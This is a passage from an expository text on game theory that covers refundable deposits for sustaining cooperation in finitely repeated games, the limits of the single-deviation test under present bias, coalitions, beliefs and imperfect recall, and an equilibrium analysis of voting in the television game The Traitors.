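The exception is necessary because of how the intermediary identifies the first deviator. If both players defected after both had cooperated and paid, player 1 would count as the first deviator and get 0 with no refund. If player 1 cooperated while player 2 defected, player 2 would be the deviator and player 1 would get −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. So the profile "always defect, never pay" fails the test at this history, even though play under that profile never reaches it. A profile that prescribes cooperation there passes, with the same tie as before.

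No single deviation is profitable at the other decision points either. At the start, cooperating alone gives −0.2 instead of 0. A player who pays a deposit while the other withholds loses at least 0.04. At every other second-period history, the first deviator is already known, so the action no longer affects the refund, and defecting gives 0.2 more than cooperating.

Both profiles are therefore subgame perfect, although each player gets 1.1 in one and 0 in the other. We can use the test to verify that a proposed profile is an equilibrium, but not to predict which equilibrium people will play. Deposits may affect that choice. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, ran experiments in which members of an agreement paid refundable deposits when they joined. They conclude that even deposits too small to deter a deviation can help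 people coordinate on cooperation. The inequalities above can't explain that effect, because a deposit enters them only as money that a player stands to lose.

### The general theorem

Salizzoni and colleagues prove that deposits work for any one-period game with finitely many players and actions, if the target path meets the following condition. In the infinitely repeated version of the game, staying on the path must, at every date, give each player a payoff at least ε > 0 higher than the best deviation followed by permanent punishment. The margin ε is fixed over time but can differ between players. There is then a number of periods T\* such that, in any game at least that long, some deposits and refunds make it subgame perfect to follow the path and pay.

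The proof sets the deposit in every period to ½(1 − δ)ε. However long the game lasts, the discounted cost of the deposits is at most ½ε, while the total held by the intermediary grows by the same amount each period. Far from the end, the margin ε covers both the cost of the deposits and the value lost because the game eventually stops. Near the end, players need the refund to keep cooperating. The number of these final periods and the refund they require don't depend on the length of the game, so if the game is long enough, the deposits can always fund the refund.

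If players are patient enough, this supports a wide range of outcomes. Suppose the players could achieve some combination of average payoffs by varying their actions over time, and it gives each player more than their worst one-period Nash equilibrium does. Then a long enough game with deposits has a subgame perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close to that combination as desired.

Subgame perfection is a stronger result than the one sought in *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2025). In that scheme, the two players agree before the game on a strategy and on how to spread the gains from cooperation over time. The stability condition requires that no player gain by leaving the cooperative path at any stage. A proof of subgame perfection must also check what players do after someone has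 left that path.

The punishment does not have to be a one-period equilibrium. Salizzoni and colleagues consider a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and universal defection would hurt everyone. After one player defects, some of the others can keep contributing, with deposits supporting their cooperation too. This wastes less than universal defection, but the defector still benefits from the fund, so the refund must be larger to deter the first defection. Because the punishment is no longer a one-period equilibrium, the proof also needs separate inequalities to rule out deviations during the punishment.

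### How many periods cooperation needs

The threshold T\* guarantees that deposits work, but it can be far larger than necessary. With the payoffs in the two-period example and the largest margin the condition allows (5), the formula gives T\* = 394, yet two periods are enough because the deposits can be chosen to suit the game.

Salizzoni and colleagues find the cheapest deposits by solving a separate linear program for each player, minimising a weighted sum of the deposits subject to the inequalities. They also require that no deposit exceed the player's payoff from cooperation in that period. Money deposited early is tied up for longer, so the cheapest plan is to collect deposits as late as the inequalities allow.

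For the prisoner's dilemma, they rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0, lone defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives r. Cooperation then requires r > 1 − δ, since below this boundary players would defect even in an infinitely repeated game. The minimum number of periods is two well above the boundary and rises near it. Two or three periods are enough for most of the prisoner's dilemmas they take from earlier research.

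With two periods, the last period requires a refund of at least 1 − r, which the first deposit has to fund. If the deposit is exactly 1 − r, cooperating in the last period is worth 1. Cooperating at the start then passes the test if r − (1 − r) + δ ≥ 1, which simplifies to r ≥ 1 − δ/2. With δ = 0.9, r must be at least 0.55, so the example with r = 0.6 passes.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, has r = 0.5 after rescaling. Two periods are therefore never enough if players discount the future at all. Three periods are enough with δ = 0.9. In the original units, deposits of 0.4, 1.6 and 0 with a refund of 2 give these comparisons:

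| Period | Cooperate and pay | Defect and withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 − 1.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.9 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 |
| 1 | 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 7.91 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 6.71 |

Without deposits, three periods of cooperation would be worth 8.13 to each player, so the deposits cost each player 0.22.

### What the intermediary has to do

The players do not have to commit to anything, since paying is in their interest whenever the profile prescribes it. The intermediary must commit to the refund rule before play begins, observe the actions and deposit decisions, hold the money safely and pay the refunds as promised. It never owes a player more than that player has deposited, so it needs no outside funding, and it does not transfer money between players.

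The intermediary can charge a fee if the players deposit enough to cover both the fee and the refunds. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that a smart contract, a program that holds and releases money automatically under preset conditions, could serve as the intermediary. They leave open what happens if the intermediary might fail, or if it sees only noisy evidence of what the players did.

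## Which deviations does a single-deviation check miss if it is done carelessly?

To show that the deposit profile was an equilibrium, we checked all 21 of each player's decision points, most of which are never reached in play. A check that skips the unreached points can miss a profitable deviation, even in a game with one player and two decisions. This is true even when the goal is only a Nash equilibrium, whose definition allows bad plans at those points.

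### Checking only on-path histories

A check that covers only on-path decisions can miss a profitable deviation that changes two choices. Suppose a player can stop and get 1, or go on and then choose up, which gives 0, or down, which gives 3. The player plans to stop, and to choose up if they go on. Only the first decision is on path, and the only single deviation at that point is to go on and then choose up as planned. This gives 0 instead of 1, so the plan passes the check, even though going on and choosing down gives 3.

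With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is a plan that no other plan beats, so "stop, up" isn't one. The check goes wrong because it values going on by assuming the player will then follow the plan, and the planned next action is a mistake. In a Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy can be a response to other players' foolish plans, such as the incumbent's empty threat, but it must do at least as well as every alternative, including those that change several actions at once.

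An on-path check can therefore show that a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, but it can't prove that the profile is one. To prove that, we can check each player at every history the player could reach by changing only their own actions. If no single deviation is profitable at any of these histories, the identity for adding up gains implies that no alternative strategy is profitable from the start.

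A careless check of (Stay out, Fight) in the entry game covers only the entrant's choice at the start, because the incumbent moves only after Enter and cannot make the entrant enter. The profile passes this check, but Fight fails the full test, which also covers the incumbent's choice after Enter.

A profile can fail this intermediate check and still be a Nash equilibrium. If down gave a payoff of 0.5 instead of 3, "stop, up" would be a Nash equilibrium, because no plan would give more than 1. It would still fail the check at the off-path history, where down is better than up. To determine exactly whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, we can work backward to find the highest payoff the player could get against the others' strategies, then compare it with the player's payoff from the profile.

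Testing several changes at once can still miss a profitable deviation if we compare payoffs only from the start of the game. Suppose a player has to go on ten times in a row to get 3. Stopping pays 1 at the first decision and 0 at any later one, and the plan is to stop at every decision. Changing nine or fewer actions never pays more than 1, but changing all ten pays 3. If we instead check single changes at every history, we find a profitable one at the tenth decision, where going on pays 3 and stopping pays 0.

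*The Weak Negotiation Function* defines a weak Nash equilibrium as a profile in which no player can gain by changing any finite number of their own actions, and a very weak one as a profile in which no player can gain by changing just one. Both definitions compare payoffs from the start of the game, which stay the same if a player changes a single off-path action. So if no player randomises, surviving every on-path single deviation shows only that a profile is a very weak Nash equilibrium. "Stop, up" is an example, as is the earlier plan never to build or open the factory. In a finite game every deviation changes finitely many actions, so weak Nash and Nash equilibrium are the same.

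The "very weak" and "weak" conditions become equivalent if we impose them in every subgame. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues prove this in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (2015) with the same undoing argument as before.

Their definition of a very weak Nash equilibrium is looser than the 2026 one because it tests only a change to the first move of the game. In one of their examples, player 1 moves first, and player 2 then picks whichever of two endings is worse for player 2. Player 2 could gain by changing that one on-path action, but the profile still meets their definition because player 2 doesn't move first. The two definitions agree when applied to every subgame, because every decision is the first move of some subgame.

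### Treating small gains as harmless

Suppose a player makes 200 choices in a row, and the plan gives up 0.05 at each. No single deviation gains more than 0.05, which might look like a rounding error, but changing every choice gains 10. If no single deviation gains more than e and a player moves at most T times, the identity limits the gain from any strategy to T × e, which this example reaches. To guarantee a total gain of at most 0.05 over 200 moves, we would need to keep the gain from each single deviation to 0.00025 or less.

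Discounting limits how much these small gains can add up to. If a player moves once per period and each gain is at most e when it occurs, the total measured from the start is at most e + δe + δ²e + …, which is less than e/(1 − δ). With a discount factor δ of 0.9, this bound is 10e, however long the game lasts.

Some economists deliberately tolerate small gains from deviating. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009, first published in 1980), Roy Radner studied an industry in which firms repeatedly choose how much to produce and settle for getting close to their best responses. This can allow cooperation in a game with a known last period, where exact equilibrium may rule it out.

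For example, suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), and each cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The best deviation is to defect only in the last period, which gains 2 and raises the player's average payoff from 3 to 3.02. Defecting any earlier gains 2 at once but loses at least as much afterwards. If players ignore average gains below 0.05, they have no reason to deviate, and both can cooperate throughout.

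This conclusion depends heavily on how we measure the gain. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that Radner's definition judges gains from the start of the game, even when the deviation comes much later. The same last-period defection can look negligible or large:

| How we measure the gain | Gain from defecting in period 100 |
|---|---|
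| Average over the game, from the start | 0.02 |
| Discounted total from the start, with δ = 0.9 | about 0.00006 |
| Payoff still to come, in period 100 | 2 |

Mailath and colleagues propose measuring the gain at the point where the player deviates. With any tolerance below 1, this measure rules out cooperation in this game, at least among profiles without randomness. Defecting in the last period gains at least 1 whatever the other player does, so both players defect then after every history, and backward induction extends this to every earlier period.

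Radner also considered a version that judges each deviation when it happens, by its effect on the average payoff over the remaining periods. Cooperation can then last until fairly close to the end. With a tolerance of 0.05, our players could cooperate for the first 61 periods and defect for the last 39. The most tempting deviation is to defect in period 61, which gains 2, or exactly 0.05 per period over the 40 periods from then on.

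In all these versions, cooperation requires a tolerance that is large enough for the length of the game. Mailath and colleagues prove that in any finite game, a small enough tolerance leaves only the exact subgame perfect equilibria, if we leave out randomness. Radner could sustain cooperation with ever smaller tolerances because he kept making the game longer.

The start-of-game version also assumes behaviour that is hard to explain. Player 1 relies on player 2 to cooperate to the end, but a player 1 who looked ahead would see that player 2 will eventually be able to gain substantially by defecting. Mailath and colleagues suggest that player 1 may not look ahead, or that players may be unable to change their strategies once play begins. But if they can't change them, it is unclear why we would require good behaviour at every later history.

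Measuring gains at the point of deviation is more useful when an economist is unsure of the payoffs. A pure strategy profile passes this test with tolerance ε exactly when it is subgame perfect in some game whose payoffs differ from the model's by at most ε/2. So if the model's payoffs may be wrong by up to ε/2, every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium of the true game will pass.

### Preferences that change over time

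The example of next year's bonus showed that the single-deviation principle requires preferences that stay consistent over time. People with *present bias* don't have such preferences, because they put extra weight on whatever happens now. Suppose a person gives every future payoff half the weight of a present one, and tomorrow can make an effort that lowers their payoff by 3 immediately and raises it by 5 later.

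| When the person judges the effort | Cost | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| When it is due | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The plan "refuse" passes the single-deviation test under the person's preferences at the moment of choice, because making the effort is then worth −0.5. But the plan is not the best one under their preferences the day before, when making the effort is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0.

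The test is still useful for predicting what the person will do. Suppose that on the day before, the person can sign a contract that imposes an immediate penalty of 1 for refusing. After signing, they would get −1 from refusing and −0.5 from making the effort, so they would make the effort. On the day before, signing is therefore worth 1 and not signing is worth 0. The plan "sign, then make the effort only if signed" passes the test at every history. Battigalli describes such a plan as a kind of "intra-personal equilibrium".

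Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, study infinitely repeated games between present-biased players. They distinguish two conditions that coincide under ordinary discounting. In a *Strotz–Pollak equilibrium*, no player can gain from a single deviation, judged by that player's preferences at the time of the move. A *sincere* subgame perfect equilibrium meets a stronger condition, that at every history each player's whole remaining strategy is the best available according to that player's preferences at that history.

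In their example, players weight the next period by 2/7 relative to the current one and discount each period after that by a further factor of 6/7. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. In the second period, player 2 can defect and get 2 then and −1 in the third period, or cooperate and get 1 in both. Later payoffs are the same either way.

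When the choice arrives, defecting is worth 2 − 2/7 = 12/7 over those two periods and cooperating is worth 1 + 2/7 = 9/7, so player 2 defects, as the profile prescribes. In the first period, both payoffs are still in the future, and player 2 weights the later one 6/7 as much as the earlier one. Up to a common factor, defecting is then worth 2 − 6/7 = 8/7 and cooperating is worth 1 + 6/7 = 13/7. Player 2 would therefore like to commit in the first period to cooperating, so the profile is not sincerely subgame perfect even though it passes the test.

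The conflict arises because the other player rewards player 2 for departing from the profile. Chade and colleagues prove that a profile that passes the test is sincerely subgame perfect if no deviation raises the deviator's payoff from the next period on. In the example, the conflict disappears if the other player responds to the unplanned cooperation with permanent defection. Player 2 then prefers to defect in the second period, both when planning ahead and when that period arrives.

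They also show that any path of play in a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium can occur in a sincere subgame perfect equilibrium, because players can respond to every deviation by playing the equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. This does not help the person facing the effort, because there is no other player whose response could change.

### Players who move together

Suppose two players each choose A or B in each of two periods. In each period, each player gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. The profile "always B" passes the single-deviation test because neither player can gain by switching to A alone. It is therefore subgame perfect, even though each player gets 0 and would get 2 if both always chose A.

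To rule out such joint deviations, we have to test groups as well as individuals. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, define a check for infinitely repeated games that works the same way in finite ones. At every history, we take each group and each combination of actions its members could choose there. We hold the other players' actions fixed, then let play continue as the profile prescribes. The profile fails if some joint change makes every member of the group better off. If no such change exists, Ali and Liu call the profile a *perfect coalitional equilibrium*. Counting each player alone as a group, there are 3 groups to test with two players and 1,023 with ten.

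In one example, three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, decide each month which two will share a room. Bella gets 2 from living with Ann, 3 from living with Carol and 1 from living alone. The profile starts with Ann and Bella together. Bella and Carol would both gain this month by moving in together, but under the profile, Ann and Carol then share from the next month on, leaving Bella alone. Bella's discounted average payoff from the move is 3(1 − δ) + δ, which is at most 2 when δ is at least 1/2, so she does not gain. Carol would still gain, but the move needs Bella's agreement.

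Punishments that hurt everyone tend to fail this check. Permanent mutual defection is the usual threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but once it starts, both players would gain by cooperating for a period. Similarly, if someone defects in the first period, the deposit profile gives both players 0 in the second, when they could get 0.6 each by cooperating. Ali and Liu find that patient players can often deter joint deviations by punishing some members of a group and not others. Punishing selectively is impossible if the members have exactly the same interests, as in the game with A and B. When that game is repeated forever, only "always A" passes the check.

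Even this group check covers only joint changes made at one history at a time, and the single-deviation principle doesn't extend to groups. Suppose Ann can help Bella in period one and Bella can help Ann in period two. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. Starting from "never help", neither act alone benefits both people, but the two together give each a net gain of 2. Each person's total gain is still the sum of their gains at each step, −1 + 3 for Ann and 3 − 1 for Bella. But a different person loses at each step, so dropping the last step can make a profitable joint plan unprofitable for one of them, as it does here for Ann.

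Whether such a plan threatens the profile depends on what people can commit to, because Bella has no reason to return the favour once Ann has helped. The group check assumes that people can agree on what to do now but cannot bind themselves for later. Robert Aumann's *strong Nash equilibrium* (1959) gives groups more power by requiring that no group gain from any joint strategy, including one its members would later abandon.

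Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this requirement too strong, because it rejects profiles over joint deviations that some of the deviating players would then abandon. In the one-period prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain by cooperating, so the game has no strong equilibrium. The finitely repeated version has none either, because the group check already rules out every profile in the last period.

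*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) assumes that players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. A *coalition-proof* equilibrium has to resist only joint deviations that are themselves safe from further deviations of the same kind. Mutual defection survives this test because each player would break an agreement to cooperate, but "both choose B" fails because the players could agree to choose A and neither would want to break that agreement. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies this approach to problems including cooperation in games with a fixed last period.

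## What changes when players do not see everything that has happened?

In many games, players have to act without knowing some of what has already happened. A card player can't see the other hands, and a firm may not know what a rival has built. The single-deviation test still works in such games only if each player's beliefs about the hidden moves are consistent from one decision to the next.

### Beliefs at information sets

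An information set is a set of histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A strategy must prescribe the same action at all of them, so a single deviation now changes the action at every history in the set.

Suppose the entrant in the entry game can enter with a large or small factory, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the size of the factory. The size does not affect the payoffs, so fighting is as bad a response as before, but subgame perfection no longer rules out the empty threat to fight. A subgame has to start at a history that the player moving there can identify, so the only subgame is now the whole game. It has a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight entry, and that equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect.

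Game theorists solve this problem by adding beliefs. A belief assigns a probability to each history in an information set, and an *assessment* combines a profile with a belief for every information set. An assessment is *sequentially rational* if, at every information set, the strategy of the player who moves there maximizes that player's expected payoff from then on, given the player's belief and the other players' strategies. Accommodating gives the incumbent a higher payoff than fighting after either kind of entry, so fighting is not sequentially rational under any belief.

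If play reaches an information set with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines the belief there by dividing the probability of each history in the set by the total probability of the set. For example, if the entrant builds a large factory with probability 0.2 and a small one with probability 0.6, the incumbent should believe after entry that the factory is large with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If the entrant always stays out, the total is zero and Bayes' rule does not determine a belief. The main equilibrium concepts differ in what they require of beliefs in that case.

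The most permissive concept accepts any sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path, and it places no restrictions on beliefs off the path. Some authors call this a weak sequential equilibrium and others a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, points out that such an equilibrium need not even be subgame perfect.

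*Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, is much stricter. When players take every available action with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines all beliefs. An assessment is *consistent* if its beliefs are the limit of such beliefs as those probabilities approach the ones in its strategy profile. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

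*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* usually lies between these two. It also combines sequential rationality with conditions on beliefs, but states the conditions directly, without the tiny probabilities. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, explains that applied researchers prefer it because sequential equilibrium involves limits that are cumbersome to construct and is not defined for games with infinitely many actions. However, authors disagree about which conditions perfect Bayesian equilibrium should impose.

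People who design the rules of a game can sometimes avoid relying on players' beliefs. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, define a *strong sequential equilibrium*, in which the prescribed action at every unreached information set is best whatever the player believes there. Accommodating after entry has this property. Chen and colleagues look for payment rules with the same property, so that a client can hire computing services to solve a problem and check each other's answers without worrying about what the services believe.

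### When the single-deviation test still works

Suppose player 1 can end the game at once and get 2, or secretly choose A or B and get 0. If player 1 chooses a letter, player 2 moves next. She can stop and get 1, or guess which letter player 1 chose. She gets 4 if she guesses correctly and 0 if she doesn't.

Player 1 ends the game at once, so both of player 2's decisions are off path and Bayes' rule does not determine her beliefs there. Suppose she would be sure of A when deciding whether to continue but sure of B when betting, even though she learns nothing in between. Her plan is "stop, bet B".

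| Decision | Her belief | Planned action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or continue | Certainly A | Stop: 1 | Continue, then bet B: 0 |
| Which letter to bet on | Certainly B | Bet B: 4 | Bet A: 0 |

The plan passes both checks but is not sequentially rational, because given her belief at the first decision, "continue, bet A" would give her a payoff of 4 instead of 1. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) give a similar example in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*.

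The undoing argument fails here at its first step. The last change in "continue, bet A" is to bet on A. According to her belief when she bets, this loses 4, so we undo it. But according to her earlier belief, undoing it lowers her payoff from 4 to 0. The gains also no longer add up, since the two single-step gains are −1 and −4 but changing both actions gains 3. These problems arise because her beliefs change between decisions. People with present bias had a similar problem because their preferences changed.

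Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, proved that the test works if each player's successive beliefs fit together. Their condition is called *pre-consistency*, and its central requirement is that players carry their beliefs forward by Bayes' rule whenever they can. Let I and J be two consecutive information sets of the same player. For each history h in J, let P(h) be the probability of reaching h, judged from the player's belief at I, if the player takes the actions that lead to J and everyone else follows the profile. Let P(J) be the sum of these probabilities. If P(J) is positive, then

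the belief in h at J = P(h)/P(J).

If P(J) is zero, reaching J contradicts what the player believed, and the condition allows any new belief.

In the betting game, nothing happens between player 2's two decisions, so her beliefs must be the same at both. If she gives A probability p, the better bet is worth the larger of 4p and 4(1 − p), which is at least 2. A plan that passes the check at the second decision makes the better bet, so continuing is worth at least 2 at the first decision. Stopping gives her only 1, so a plan that stops there fails the check.

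The theorem is that, under this condition, an assessment is sequentially rational exactly when no player can gain by changing their action at one information set, given their belief there. Watson's proof adapts the undoing argument, using a version of the condition called *minimal consistency*. It again starts with a strategy t that does better than the planned strategy s, now judged from some information set I, and changes t back to s at the last stage where the two differ.

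This return affects some information sets that the player might reach from I. At each of them, the condition ensures that the belief carried forward from I matches the belief the player holds there. Since the assessment passes the test, returning to s does not lower the player's payoff at any of these sets. The player's expected payoff at I is an average over these sets and over plays that miss them, so it does not fall either. The rest of the argument is the same as before.

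Andrés Perea's later paper, *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, shows that a weaker condition, *updating consistency*, is both sufficient and necessary for the one-deviation property. If an assessment violates it, there are payoffs for which the assessment passes every single-deviation check even though some player could gain by changing several actions.

These conditions restrict only beliefs that a player could hold one after another. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, describe a game in which Isa chooses left or right while Joe chooses whether to quit. Isa is sure that Joe will quit, but he continues. She may then expect different things of Joe depending on whether she went left or right, although she has learned the same about him either way. This difference can't make the test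 give a wrong result, because no play of the game goes through both situations.

The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium always meet the condition, so a consistent assessment is a sequential equilibrium exactly when it passes the single-deviation test. Graf and colleagues use this to compute all the sequential equilibria of a finite game. At each information set, no action can be worth more than the player's current expected payoff, and any action the player takes with positive probability must be worth exactly that much. Adding equations for consistency gives a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities that a computer can solve.

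The theorem also matters for reading definitions of sequential rationality, because some authors compare whole strategies while others, including Watson, compare only single changes. Bonanno notes that the two are equivalent only under a condition like pre-consistency. An author who compares single changes and puts no condition on off-path beliefs would accept "stop, bet B".

### What "Bayes' rule where applicable" leaves open

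Beliefs can meet the condition of Hendon and colleagues and still be unreasonable. Watson gives an example, which we can describe as a sale. A product is good or bad with equal probability, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The seller chooses a test, and the buyer sees both the test's design and its result. Buying a good product is worth 1 to the buyer, buying a bad one is worth −2, and not buying is worth 0. The seller only wants to make the sale.

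The best test for the seller always passes a good product and passes a bad one half the time. A product then passes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one that passes is good with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Buying it is worth 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0, so the buyer is just willing to buy. The seller makes a sale with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a perfectly accurate test.

There is nevertheless a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller chooses the accurate test. If the seller chose the lenient test instead and the product passed, the buyer would be certain the product was bad and refuse to buy it. Bayes' rule does not exclude this belief, because the seller chooses the lenient test with probability zero. Refusing is the buyer's best response to the belief, so the single-deviation check does not exclude the refusal either. But the seller doesn't know the product's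 quality, so the choice of test can't be evidence about that quality.

Watson's *plain consistency* excludes such beliefs. Suppose a player regards two parts of what they are uncertain about as independent, and then learns one fact about each part. The player should update the two parts separately. If Bayes' rule works for one part, the player has to use it there, even if the fact about the other part was a complete surprise. In symbols, let p be the player's earlier belief about one part, and let E be what the player has learned about that part. If p(E) is positive, the new probability of any event X in that part is

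p(X and E)/p(E),

whatever the player has learned about the other part.

The buyer has learned that the seller unexpectedly chose the lenient test and that the product passes it, which had probability 3/4. The updated probability that the product is good is therefore 2/3. If the seller instead uses a test that passes bad products 49% of the time, the buyer strictly prefers to buy after a pass, and the seller makes a sale with probability 0.745. The accurate test is no longer an equilibrium choice, and Watson shows that under plain consistency the seller always chooses the lenient test.

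Many papers reach the same answer without analysing the whole game. They work out how the buyer would respond to each test as if somebody had imposed it, then pick the best test for the seller. Watson points out that this relies on an assumption about the buyer's beliefs after an unexpected test, which authors often leave unstated. Some authors say only that they apply Bayes' rule "where applicable", which could mean only on the equilibrium path, between a player's successive information sets, or separately to each independent part of a belief.

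Plain consistency is weaker than the consistency condition in sequential equilibrium. It allows, for example, two players with the same information to respond to a surprise with different beliefs. Watson lets the analyst decide how widely to impose plain consistency. Even a limited use of it implies subgame perfection, because players who reach a subgame have learned nothing about how others will act inside it and so have no reason to change their expectations.

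### Why players have to remember

The proof of the theorem also assumes *perfect recall*, which means that players remember what they knew and did earlier. Formally, every history in an information set must contain the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. This ensures that no play reaches the same information set twice.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a well-known problem that violates this assumption. An absent-minded driver comes to two exits that look the same, and at the second does not remember passing the first. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both. The two exits form one information set, so a driver who doesn't randomise has only two plans, "exit" and "continue". A driver who follows "exit" leaves at the first exit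 and gets 0, while one who follows "continue" passes both and gets 1.

"Continue" is the better plan, but it fails the test. A driver who follows it and comes to an exit cannot tell which one it is. If the driver gives each a probability of 1/2, exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1. This calculation is misleading as a guide to planning because a driver who planned to exit would leave at the first exit and never reach the second.

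With other payoffs, a bad plan can pass the test. Suppose the first exit pays 2, the second pays 0 and driving past both pays 1.5. For a driver who plans to continue, exiting seems to be worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so "continue" passes. But the plan "exit" pays 2, because the driver leaves at the first exit. The undoing argument fails here because it assumes that each play visits an information set at most once, and a driver who continues visits the same one twice.

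Randomising makes it harder to define a single deviation. In the original problem, a driver who continues with probability p at each exit has an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. On reaching an exit, a driver who uses this p should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first, because the driver reaches the second exit, on average, twice for every three times they reach the first.

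Suppose the driver can change only the action at the current exit and would still continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so the best plan passes the single-deviation test. If any change would apply at both exits, however, the best plan fails. The only plan that then passes is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the driver's wish to change plans. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

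### Voting in *The Traitors*

In *Vote-Left*, Knight (2026) applies the single-deviation principle to *The Traitors*, a television game in which a few Traitors, who know one another, hide among a larger group of Faithful. Each day, all the players vote at the same time. The player with the most votes leaves the game and reveals their role, and ties are broken at random. Each night, the Traitors "murder" one of the Faithful, who also leaves. The Faithful win when no Traitors remain, and the Traitors win once they make up at least half of the players. In Knight's model, players win only if they are still in the game when their side wins.

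If the Faithful vote at random, the Traitors can all vote for the same Faithful player without standing out. Under Knight's Vote-Left protocol, each player votes for the next surviving player in an agreed order, so everyone gets one vote and chance decides who leaves. A player who votes differently gives someone a second vote, which eliminates that person, but everybody can see who did it.

Players who deviate join a queue. On the following days, everyone else votes for the player at the front of the queue until that player has left. Once the queue is empty, they return to Vote-Left.

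This punishment comes in time if n > 2m + 2, where n is the number of players and m is the number of Traitors. A day and a night remove two players. Even if both are Faithful, more than 2m players remain, so the Faithful still outnumber the Traitors and can vote out a deviator without the Traitors' help. For example, if seven players remain and two are Traitors, a deviation leaves at worst three Faithful and two Traitors. If six players remain and two are Traitors, it can leave two of each, and the Traitors win before anyone can punish them.

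A single-deviation check doesn't cover Traitors who deviate together, so Knight proves separately that the punishment deters them too. Before the deviation, the Faithful outnumber the Traitors by at least three. The day and night of the deviation reduce this lead by at most two. Each later day removes one deviating Traitor, and each later night removes one of the Faithful. The lead therefore stays at one or more until all the deviators have left, so none of them can win.

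This assumes that each Traitor cares only about their own win. A Traitor who also wanted the other Traitors to win might accept punishment for their sake. Knight checked every situation with up to 25 players and five Traitors in which punishment would arrive in time. Such a sacrifice helps the Traitors in eight of those situations, by at most 1.9 percentage points.

### Ending the game before the punishment

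As long as there is still time to punish a deviator, only one kind of deviation can end the game before the punishment. When a single Traitor is left, a Faithful player can gamble by voting for a suspect instead of the next player in the order. The suspect then gets two votes and leaves. If the suspect was the Traitor, the Faithful win at once; otherwise, the others vote out the gambler the next day. Under Vote-Left, the votes and murders give no information about roles, so each of the other n − 1 players is equally likely to be the Traitor. The gamble therefore wins with probability 1/(n − 1), and Vote-Left is an equilibrium only if complying does at least as well.

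It is not an equilibrium for everyone, including the Traitors, to follow Vote-Left and its punishments to the end of the game, because a Traitor gains by deviating near the end. With four players and one Traitor left, a Traitor who complies has a 1/4 chance of having to leave. The Traitor could instead give one of the Faithful a second vote, which removes that player. After the night's murder, only the Traitor and one other player remain, so the Traitor wins.

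Suppose the Faithful still follow Vote-Left to the end, but once n ≤ 2m + 2, the Traitors abandon it and all vote for the same Faithful player. This profile is not an equilibrium because a Faithful player does better by gambling. The Faithful are sure to lose once four or fewer players remain with a Traitor among them. With five players left, complying therefore wins only if chance removes the Traitor that day, with probability 1/5, while gambling wins with probability 1/4. With six players left, the probabilities are 1/6 and 1/5.

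Knight repairs the protocol by having the Faithful vote at random once n is no greater than 2m + 2, though they still punish anyone who deviated earlier. With one Traitor among four players, the Faithful then win with probability 1/4, and with one among three, they win with probability 1/3. This makes it more valuable to survive until then. With five players left, a Faithful player who complies wins at once with probability 1/5. With probability 2/5, the Traitor stays and this player survives both the vote and the night. The total is

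1/5 + 2/5 × 1/3 = 1/3.

With six players left, it is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/4 = 7/24.

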